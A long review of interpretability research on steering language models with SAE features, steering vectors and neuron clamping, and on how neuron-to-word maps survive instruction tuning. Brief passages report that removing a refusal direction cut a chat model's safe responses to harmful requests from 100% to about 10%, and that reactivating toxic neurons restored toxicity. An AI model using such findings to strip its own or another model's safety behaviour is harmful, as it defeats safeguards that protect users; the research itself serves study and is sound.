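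SAE features can do much better than the AxBench average if researchers choose them carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature was a good match for "baseball", for example, if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They also required evidence that the feature affects the output, and kept only the 50 best matches for each site. They clamped each feature at values from 100 to 575 and chose the value by cross-validation.

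These features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen emphasise that they chose the strength separately for each feature, although by their own description Wu and colleagues did the same for each concept. Better feature selection is therefore a more likely reason for the improvement. Keeping only the best matches also means the result describes the most promising features, not typical ones.

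A prompt is a simpler way to make a model mention dogs, and it usually works better than any of these interventions. Clamping is more useful for testing what a neuron does. A low AxBench score doesn't necessarily mean that such a test failed, because clamping a neuron can raise the probability of "dog" exactly as its weights predict and still not produce a good answer that mentions dogs.

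## Whether a clear projection predicts successful steering

Projecting a neuron's weights takes far less computation than clamping the neuron at several values on many prompts, so it would be useful if neurons with clear word lists also steered well. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do on a large sample of neurons. The closest studies use SAE features or steering vectors, which are directions computed from a model's activations and added to the residual stream. Their conclusions conflict, partly because their definitions of "readable" and "successful" differ.

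### Steering vectors for a single word

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports the most favourable result. Every prompt in the study has a one-token answer, such as "cold" after "The opposite of hot is". At each layer, Billa applies the logit lens to the residual stream and computes

A_lin = share of prompts for which the lens's top token is the correct answer

If the lens ranks the right answer first for 14 of 20 prompts, A_lin is 0.7. Computing A_lin takes one run of the model per prompt and no training.

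To make a steering vector, Billa picks one answer, averages the stream over the prompts with that answer, and subtracts the average over the other prompts. Adding this vector to the stream on the other prompts should make the chosen answer more likely, and Billa measures success by how much its probability rises.

Billa compared 24 concepts with two possible answers each, in five models. A concept's highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in probability. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank items in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Comparing layers instead of concepts gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while adding one at layer 13, where A_lin is zero, had no effect.

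This way of scoring success favours A_lin. After a late layer, the model does little except normalisation and unembedding, so adding a vector d raises a token's logit by roughly u · d. A_lin is computed with the same matrix, at the same layer and for the same tokens. The high correlation is useful to someone who wants to promote a particular word, but it is weak evidence that A_lin predicts how well a vector steers the subject or tone of a whole text.

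The correlation is also weaker in some comparisons:

- Both A_lin and the steering effect increase with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation across layers is about 0.5.
- Concepts with an A_lin near zero almost never steer, which raises the correlation across concepts. Among the rest, it is about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.
- When the groups of prompts differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18.

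A low A_lin can also mean that the model doesn't know the answers. On prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly, A_lin was never above 0.17.

Steering hardly worked for two concepts with a moderate A_lin. For odd and even numbers, the steering vector's own projection ranked "odd" only 13,440th, so the vector pointed at the wrong words. For gender, the vector pointed at "she", but the probability rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Billa attributes the small rise to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, but that left plenty of room for a larger rise.

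The closest equivalent of a neuron's word list is the projection of the steering vector itself. In three models, the target token's score in that projection correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84, so it predicts success somewhat less well than A_lin.

The plain logit lens was better than the tuned lens for choosing which layer to steer. In four of five groups of prompts, steering at the layer chosen with the logit lens gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect, while the tuned lens identified the best layer only for geography. The tuned lens is trained to predict what later layers will do, so it can show an answer before the residual stream contains it in a form the unembedding matrix can decode. This comparison is rough because two of the five steering vectors came from only three or four prompts with the target answer.

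### Steering vectors for a task

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples. Nadaf computed these vectors by averaging the stream over 15 prompts with examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming a capital or forming the past tense, in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

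For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy was above 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, its top ten tokens included the correct answer for more than 10% of the prompts. Nadaf applied the lens to prompts with no examples, before any steering.

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
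| Lens didn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Steering succeeded in 95% of the cases where the lens found the answer and in 91% of the cases where it didn't. By these thresholds, the lens hardly predicts success. But steering failed only four times, so there was little to predict. A task could also pass the 10% threshold if the model could already do it without steering.

Nadaf focuses on the ten cases where steering succeeded and the lens failed. The clearest case is naming capitals in the base version of Llama, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens only 5.6%.

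Part of this gap may come from the scoring. After steering, the model named the capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens found it for at most 7.8% of the prompts at any layer, including the last, where the lens gives the model's next-token prediction. This could happen if the model usually produced the answer a few tokens later, since Nadaf accepts it anywhere in the first five tokens, or if the lens test looked for a slightly different token, such as "Paris" without its leading space. Three of the ten cases involve naming a word's first letter, where an answer counts as correct if the letter appears anywhere in three generated tokens, which can easily happen by chance.

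Nadaf also checked whether the lens fails only because early layers use different coordinates. A tuned lens recovered the answer in only one of 14 cases, though the main count lists ten such cases, not 14. This result doesn't rule out the coordinate explanation, because Nadaf's tuned lens can only rescale and shift each dimension separately. It can't correct for rotated coordinates, as Belrose and colleagues' version can by using a full matrix.

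A small neural network trained to read the answer from the stream did better, succeeding in five of the ten cases. As a control for guessing, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers. This control was necessary for the task of naming an object's colour. The first network had the right colour in its top ten for over 80% of objects, but the control did just as well by listing common colours.

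The function vectors show that a direction can steer very well even when its projection is a jumbled list of tokens. Even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber" and almost no correct answers. You wouldn't expect a vector for "form the past tense" to list particular verbs, because the right verb depends on the prompt. The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception, because in the base version of Llama most of its top tokens were single characters, though not the correct letters.

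Function vectors often worked best in early layers, such as layer 4 of 32 for capitals in Llama, but the lens usually revealed answers only after layer 20. Billa's vectors had no effect in early layers, probably because they specify an answer, while function vectors specify an operation that later layers can carry out.

### SAE features with equally clear lists

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show that a clear token list doesn't guarantee successful steering with SAE features either. They studied 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they projected the decoder direction onto the vocabulary and gave the top 20 tokens two scores.

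The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also in its list. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model produce the listed words. The researchers run the model on "In my experience," with and without a strong push, find the highest-ranked listed token each time, and compute

weighted probability = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

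The output score is the weighted probability with the push minus the one without it.

Two features from the smaller model illustrate the difference. A feature in layer 8 has five spellings of "primary" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an equally clear list about hair, an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model describe a girl's messy hair in a coherent sentence.

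Features in the first half of the models mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that often follow the top token. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

Selecting features by output score improved steering. When the researchers kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed words in a 20-token text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping only features from late layers, without using the output score, raised it to about 0.8. The output-score test is partly circular, because the selection and the result depend on the same 20 words. It mainly shows that an effect on one neutral prompt carries over to others.

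A better test uses AxBench's concepts and its judge model. The table shows scores for the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers.

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's original result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their best result with the original one. Their features scored higher than the original even without selection. Within their setup, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Selection also dropped concepts whose features had low output scores, so the averages with and without it cover different concepts. The best of these scores is about half the score for prompting.

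Measuring the output score requires a small intervention on the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for a predictor that needs only the weights and doesn't involve words. They measured how strongly they had to push an SAE feature to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Features whose decoder directions had many similar neighbours usually needed a smaller push, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. A push along one direction also moves the stream along similar ones, which may add to the effect. The study covers only refusal, and the researchers had already removed features that hardly affected the output in most of their tests.

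### Neurons that gradients miss

Liu provides indirect evidence about ordinary neurons. The neuron that switches Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese did so on all 12 test prompts, yet a gradient-based measure of importance ranked it in the bottom few percent. The same kind of measure ranked the neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add last of 61.

A gradient estimates the effect of a very small change in the neuron's activation. For the difference between the logits of two tokens, it is approximately

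(u₁ − u₂) · (J v)

where v is the neuron's output vector and J is the table of derivatives that the J-lens averages, here for a single prompt. The plain word list leaves out J. A low gradient and a flat word list are therefore different things, and you can have either without the other.

Suppose a neuron writes in the "dog" direction, but a later layer removes whatever it writes. "Dog" is at the top of the neuron's list, but the gradient is zero. Now suppose another neuron writes in a third dimension that doesn't directly affect "dog" or "tax", and a later neuron adds to "dog" only when the value in that dimension is above 4. If the value starts at zero, pushing the earlier neuron by 1 does nothing, so its gradient is zero too. Pushing it by 10 raises the value to 6 above the threshold, which could greatly increase the logit of "dog", even though neither the word list nor the gradient shows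 this effect.

Liu argues that many effective neurons resemble the second example, because they write in directions that matter only after later layers have processed them. The arithmetic neuron is an exception. Liu says it writes partly along the direction that determines which operation the model chooses, so its word list may well be informative. We can't tell from the gradient results alone what either neuron's list looks like.

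Timing may explain why the gradient misses the arithmetic neuron. At all 13 doses tested, no answer switched to the product within the first six generated tokens, and the product first appeared by the eighth. A gradient for the next token doesn't measure an effect that develops later. This explanation doesn't work for the language neuron, which changes the first token at most effective doses. Liu also tried ranking neurons by how quickly their gradient changes as the dose increases. This put the arithmetic neuron first of the 61, but in a scan of 200 neurons it ranked some highly that had no effect when clamped.

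### The best layers for reading and steering

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) examines when a model starts to write its answer in the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. Oskin trained nine models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 and analysed the five that trained successfully. The study projects what each attention or feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream onto the vocabulary, then measures the angle between the result and the final logits. An angle of zero means the layer promotes exactly what the model finally predicts, and 90 degrees means it contributes nothing towards that prediction.

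Attention layers stayed between 75 and 96 degrees. Feed-forward layers stayed near 85 degrees for most of the model, then dropped to about 55 degrees at the end. On average, the logit lens settled on the final prediction at layer 9 of 12, and for 39% of tokens it did so only at the last layer.

Oskin thinks this separation is useful because attention mixes information from different positions, which would otherwise blur their predictions together. To test this, Oskin took the vectors that attention mixes and rotated them 10 degrees towards the output directions. This did 64 times as much damage as rotating them in a random direction. When each position kept its own vector instead of mixing, the two rotations did almost the same amount of damage.

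These angles don't show that neurons in early and middle layers have flat word lists. A layer that writes "dog" when the next word is "barks" has an angle of nearly 90 degrees, even though its projection has a clear topic. In OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, the unembedding matrix maps only a few directions to nearly zero, and those are the ones entropy neurons use. Oskin also didn't test steering.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested both reading and steering, using emotion vectors in three models that take text, sound and images. They measured reading with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the emotion from the activations, so "best reading layer" here doesn't refer to the logit lens. They measured steering with a separate classifier that rated the emotion of the generated text.

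| Model | Best reading layer (depth) | Best steering layer (depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (100%) | 20 (74%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) |

In Qwen, adding the vector for joy at layer 18 raised the classifier's joy score by 15 percentage points. At layer 27, the best reading layer, the score rose by 2 points, the same as for a random direction. The effect at layer 18 was therefore about seven times as large. Wang and colleagues emphasise a 26-fold gap, which compares steering at four layers at once with steering at layer 27 alone.

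They also conclude that steering works best in the same range of depths in all three models. The evidence from MiniCPM is weak, because even steering it at four layers had no clear effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the best layers for changing a model's output language vary by model and language pair, so a universal range seems unlikely.

The researchers used the logit lens in one analysis of Qwen. The name of the target emotion typically entered the lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23, four layers after the average steering effect peaked. Choosing a layer by the lens, as Billa recommends, would therefore have meant steering too late. The discrepancy probably comes from different measures of success. Raising the probability of "joy" as the next word requires little computation in later layers, whereas making a whole passage joyful requires much more.

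### Does projection work for words but not behaviours?

One way to reconcile these results is that projection suits directions that name a word in late layers, and misses directions that change what later layers compute. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula that helps explain why this might happen. For a small push, the change in a concept's probability is approximately

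capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's logits after passing through the later layers. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in the current text. Alignment is whether the push raises the logits of the concept's words rather than those of other words. In tests with 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the push suppress the concept.

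A clear word list is evidence of alignment only if the later layers leave the direction mostly unchanged, and it is not evidence of responsiveness, which depends on the prompt. If a small push raises only the logit of "dog", the word's probability p rises by about p × (1 − p) times the change in the logit. When "dog" starts at 5%, adding 0.1 to its logit raises its probability by about 0.5 percentage points. In a text about tax, where it might start at 0.01%, the same push adds only about 0.001 points. Shafran and Geva also found that a direction's alignment with a concept varies between texts, so no fixed list can fully predict its effect.

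Several findings fit the proposed explanation. Billa's vectors for single words worked in the late layers, where the answers were readable through the lens. SAE features that promoted the words in their lists were also most common in those layers. Function vectors steered the model from early layers even though their word lists were jumbled, and the arithmetic neuron needed several tokens to take effect. The "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues steered also fits, because it influences what kind of answer the model gives, while the specific answer depends on the question.

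Other findings fit less well. The vector for "odd" failed even though the concept can be expressed in a single word and the lens could partly read it. Selected SAE features steered better at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B than at layer 31, so effective features with clear lists aren't confined to late layers. In the instruct version of Mistral, a function vector for naming colours made the answer readable partway through the model, raising the lens's success rate from 1% to 92%. A function vector that made Llama name capitals left almost no trace in the model's intermediate layers, so models may differ in how they carry out a task. The language neuron is also hard to fit, since it controls a behaviour but affects the first token immediately.

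Most of this evidence comes from directions without a gate. A direct test on neurons would sample some with clear word lists and some with flat ones from every layer, then clamp each to positive and negative values at the same relative dose. A judge would rate whether the resulting text was about the listed concept, even when it used none of the listed words. The output score would also be easy to adapt to neurons, by clamping each one in both directions on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words at the corresponding end of its list become more likely. Testing all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B this way would take 917,504 runs, two per neuron, so it would make sense to use the word lists to choose candidates first.

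## How the mapping changes after instruction tuning

Many of the neurons described so far come from base models. Their neuron-to-word maps apply to the instruct versions only if instruction tuning leaves them mostly intact. Tuning can change a neuron's weight vectors, the unembedding matrix, and when and how strongly the neuron activates. A vocabulary projection depends only on the first two, so a base model and its instruct version can have identical word lists even if their neurons activate in very different contexts and at very different strengths.

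### Top tokens in Llama 3.1 8B

Davies compared the top token of every input vector in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The top token was the same for 75.4% of the neurons, including the "dog" neuron, and changed for about 113,000 of the 458,752. Unrelated vectors would rarely share a top token, so tuning preserves much of the mapping.

Some of the 113,000 neurons counted as changed may have kept the same concept. For example, the "dog" neuron's list also contains "puppy" and words for "dog" in other languages. If "puppy" had overtaken "dog", the neuron would have counted as changed.

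Near-ties in flat lists are probably a bigger problem. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that this model's layers changed by an average of 4.5% of the length of the original weights. Suppose a neuron has no clear concept and its token scores follow a bell curve. With 128,256 tokens, the top token leads the next one by only about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Changing the input vector by 4.5% of its length in a random direction moves each score by about 0.045 standard deviations, enough to change the top token in roughly one list in ten. Changes in the unembedding matrix would add to this. Many of the 113,000 neurons may therefore have had no clear concept before tuning.

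The measure can also miss real changes. A neuron could keep "dog" as its top word while unrelated words replace "dogs" and "puppy" below it. Davies compared only input vectors, so the words that a neuron promotes could have changed without affecting the 75.4% figure.

The overlap between the top 50 tokens before and after tuning would be less sensitive to near-ties than a comparison of the top token alone. Splitting the results by vocabulary kurtosis would be more useful still. If neurons with sharply peaked lists kept their top token much more often than 75.4% of the time, most of the changes would be near-ties. If they kept it less often, instruction tuning would be changing the neurons that people want to map. Davies doesn't split the results by kurtosis or by layer, and nobody seems to have published either comparison for a base model and its instruct version.

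### How far the weights move

Several studies directly compare the weights of base and instruct models. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, the cosine similarity between their layers was above 0.99 in all eight pairs of models. Tuning changed every one of the 291 weight tensors in Llama 3.1 8B, but only slightly. A change that is 4.5% as large as the original weights and perpendicular to them gives a cosine of about 0.999. The amount of change varies between releases, with the Llama 3.2 models changing 10 to 20 times as much as Mistral.

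These averages could hide large changes in a few neurons. If tuning reversed one of the 14,336 input vectors in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and left the others alone, the cosine for the whole up-projection matrix would fall by only about 0.00014 (assuming vectors of equal length). Anyone who wants to reuse a particular neuron should compute the cosine for that neuron's vectors, which takes almost no time.

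Feed-forward weights may also change more than the rest of the model. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) found that the total change in Llama models was consistently larger in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, although feed-forward layers also have more weights. *DOCS* (2025) compared Yi-1.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with their instruct versions, using a different similarity index, and every matrix scored above 0.7. The up-projection and down-projection followed similar trends. This suggests that output vectors change about as much as input vectors, but repeating Davies's comparison on output vectors would test this more directly.

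### When the unembedding matrix moves

A neuron's list can change even if none of its own weights do. In the toy model, a neuron with the output vector (2, 0) scores 2 for "dog" and 1.6 for "cat". If tuning lengthens the unembedding vector of "cat" by 30%, from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.04, 0.78), its score rises to 2.08 and "cat" moves to the top of the list.

For an output vector, this changes the neuron's effect, because the neuron now raises the logit of "cat" slightly more than that of "dog". For an input vector, only the label changes. The neuron still takes the dot product of the same vector with the residual stream, so it responds to the same states as before. Some of the changes that Davies counted may be only changes of label, although Davies doesn't say whether the instruct model's neurons were projected through that model's unembedding matrix or the base model's. Projecting the base model's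 neurons through both matrices would show how much the token lists change because of the unembedding alone.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compares the unembedding matrices of two base models with those of their instruct versions. It applies a singular value decomposition to each matrix and takes the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest singular vectors. A coherence score measures how similar these tokens' unembedding vectors are to one another.

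In Gemma-2-2B, the groups of tokens stayed the same, and every coherence score changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several groups changed completely, from punctuation and brackets in the base model to words and word pieces from Turkish, Korean and English in the instruct version. The coherence of one such group fell from 0.33 to 0.23.

The regrouping in Qwen may be smaller than it looks. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. A flip swaps the top and bottom of the token list, so someone who reads only the top 20 tokens could mistake it for a new group.

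Another problem is that many of Qwen's singular vectors have nearly equal strength. From the second to the twentieth, the strengths fall only from 22.9 to 14.3, or about 0.5 per step. When two strengths are this close, a small change in the matrix can mix their vectors thoroughly. The individual groups then look new even though the matrix has barely changed. Gemma's strongest vectors are further apart in strength, so they are harder to mix. Comparing each token's unembedding vector before and after tuning would avoid both problems.

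*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the unembedding matrix changed more than other parts of the models it compared, but kept most of its structure. The learned normalisation weights can affect how a neuron's top tokens are ranked, but within each layer they changed only by a common factor. This scales all token scores equally and preserves their ranking, so normalisation is unlikely to explain why neurons get new top tokens.

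### The topics of whole layers

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) came closest to comparing word lists before and after instruction tuning. They compared LLaMA with its chat version, Vicuna, and Mistral with its instruct version. Because single neurons were often hard to interpret, they computed the 300 main directions along which each layer's output vectors vary. They listed the top 15 words for each direction and had ChatGPT describe the words' theme and the kinds of task they could be useful for.

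| Directions useful for | LLaMA | Vicuna | Mistral | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.5% | 53.5% | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| Coding | 28.6% | 29.5% | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| Maths | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Translation | 26.3% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 23.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning rotates existing knowledge towards the tasks users ask for. The shifts are small, at most about two percentage points. Coding increased in both model families, while writing increased in one and decreased in the other. The significance tests seem to be based on five repeated runs of ChatGPT over the same models, so they account for inconsistency in ChatGPT's annotations but not for differences between training runs.

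These totals also can't show whether a particular direction kept its topic, because the table would look the same if one direction changed from coding to writing and another from writing to coding. The 300 directions cover only about 22% of the variation among the output vectors of Vicuna's neurons, so the table leaves out most of that variation.

### Toxic neurons that keep their words

A model's behaviour can change even if its neurons' word lists stay the same. For example, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium to produce less toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

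Before the training, the researchers built a toxicity detector from the model's last layer and found the 128 output vectors most similar to it. Many of these vectors' word lists consisted of swear words or insults, and one contained "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors from the residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so at least that vector's effect matched its word list.

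DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic vectors almost untouched. Every set of weights in the model, including the token embeddings, had a cosine above 0.99 with its earlier version. What fell was the toxic neurons' activations. Lee and colleagues attribute this to small changes throughout the model, which together shift the stream by some vector d before it reaches these neurons. With k for a neuron's reading vector, the reading becomes

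k · (x + d) = k · x + k · d

If a neuron's reading was 1 and the shift contributes −1.5, the reading falls to −0.5. A ReLU neuron would then switch off, even though its reading and output vectors haven't changed. The toxic neurons are still in the model, and Lee and colleagues could make it toxic again by reactivating them.

The finding that the weights barely change has held up better than the explanation of why toxicity falls. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of DPO training to GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. The output vectors from before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. To measure how much the toxic neurons mattered, they set only those neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average post-DPO activations. They did this for neurons with at least one toxic word among their top ten tokens, and separately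 for the 256 neurons most similar to a toxicity detector. The table shows how much of DPO's effect each change reproduced.

| Model | Neurons with a toxic word in their top ten | Effect reproduced | Effect reproduced by 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

In Llama, only seven neurons have a toxic word near the top of their list, and together they account for 2% of the effect. The rest comes from tiny shifts spread over the whole model. The average activation of most neurons changed by only 0.66%. Slightly more than half of the neurons in each model moved the output away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity.

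Yang and colleagues divided the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma, and had a larger effect than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral. But the four groups together contain more than half of the model's neurons, all selected because their changes reduced toxicity. The experiment therefore shows that small shifts can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't show that a small set of neurons is responsible.

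The neurons' word lists are almost the same before and after DPO, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that the training did nothing. Searching the lists for toxic words finds a few neurons that explain very little of the training's effect. These experiments cover only one narrow kind of preference training, and a full instruction-tuning run can change the weights more.

### Features and directions in chat models

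Studies of SAE features also suggest that tuning mostly changes how a model uses its directions. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and tested them on the corresponding chat models. The reconstructions got about 7 to 8% worse overall. Most of this loss came from using conversations instead of ordinary web text, and only 2 to 3% came from switching models. The Qwen models lost the least, possibly because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

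The features still worked, but different ones were often active in the chat models. On identical text, the base and chat models' internal vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for 13 to 17% of tokens. At those tokens, 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The top-token problem may again explain some of this difference, since an SAE with 65,536 features can have several near-duplicates, and a small shift could replace one with another.

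A test on refusals gives stronger evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers selected the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features appeared in both sets. The researchers then combined each set into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the features selected using the chat model, but only to about 70% with those selected using the base model. All the features came from an SAE trained on the base model, so the base model already had these directions, but you couldn't tell from it which ones the chat model would use to refuse.

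Whether a direction transfers from the base model to the instruct model seems to depend on what it represents. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using the base model's truthfulness direction recognised true statements in the instruct model about as well as one using the instruct model's own direction. The two differed by less than four percentage points on all six datasets.

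For refusal, by contrast, adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues used different prompt templates and token positions for the base and instruct models, which may explain some of the gap. The base model's direction can still work outside the base model. Adding it to a version trained only on example responses, without preference training, made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

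*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) controls for differences in prompts by giving the base and instruct models the same text and measuring at the same position. In all six model pairs, the feed-forward layers still wrote more strongly towards refusal after tuning.

Du and colleagues also ran the only neuron-level test in this group that uses vocabulary projection. They selected ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each model. Llama-3.1-8B shared eight of the ten with its instruct version, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each shared nine with theirs. A layer has thousands of neurons, so this much overlap can't be chance. The result is encouraging for maps based on weights, but entropy neurons are a special case because their vocabulary projections matter for being flat, with no tokens standing out.

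### Which neurons stay important

Other recent studies rank neurons by their influence on the model and check whether the ranking survives tuning. Their results seem to conflict.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies OLMoE and Instella, two models that use only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token. The typical correlation between neuron rankings in the base model and the version trained on example responses was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. It was above 0.997 in all later stages, including preference training, so supervised training on example responses accounted for nearly all the change. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that base and instruct models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3-MoE and Llama 3 families share most of their "keystone neurons", a small set with an outsized effect on the model. The overlap was much lower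 in Gemma 3, though the neurons were spread over the layers in much the same way.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found far less overlap. For each of three tasks, it selected the 200 most important neurons in a base model and in its instruct version.

| Task | Shared in Llama-3.2-1B | Shared in Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 17 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
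| Naming capitals | 29 of 200 | 58 of 200 |
| Making verbs agree with subjects | 39 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

The table doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. Two random sets of 200 would share hardly any neurons, so even an overlap of 17 is well above chance. A neuron that falls from 190th to 210th also drops out of the set, although its role has barely changed. Both results can be right if tuning mostly preserves the overall ranking but reorders the top neurons for a given task.

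*H-Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in instruct models whose activations help predict when the model will state something false. It avoids the cutoff problem by training a classifier on these neurons in the instruct model and applying it to the base model, where it still worked. Instruction tuning had changed the neurons' weights very little.

### Reusing a base model's map

The word lists are hardly worth carrying over, because Davies's method can compute new ones in seconds. The parts of a map that take a lot of work are better candidates for reuse, such as descriptions based on activating texts, ROTATE's channels or clamping experiments. A reasonable test is to compute the cosine between the neuron's gate, input and output vectors before and after tuning, and to compare the top 50 tokens of each list. If the cosines are close to 1 and the lists largely agree, the old description of the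 neuron's words probably still applies.

You would still have to check the activations by running the instruct model on conversations in its own chat format. For a gated neuron, you would also need to check the activation's sign as well as its size, since a shift in the residual stream could reverse the neuron's effect while all three vocabulary lists stay the same. Checking activations matters most for behaviours that tuning is meant to change, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding insults. A neuron for dogs is a safer candidate, and Davies's "dog" neuron still made the instruct model talk about dogs when clamped.

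Instruction tuning may also affect clamping in the late layers, where the word lists are most reliable. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) found that next-token predictions settle later in the network in instruct models than in base models. In experiments that swapped parts between the two versions, the late feed-forward layers had the largest effect on this delay. The best clamping dose could therefore change even for a neuron whose weights did not, so the sweep should be repeated on the instruct model.

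If a developer releases intermediate versions of a model, it may be better to map the neurons in the version already fine-tuned on example responses. In OLMoE and Instella, the neuron rankings hardly changed after that stage, so this map should need fewer corrections than one made on the base model.
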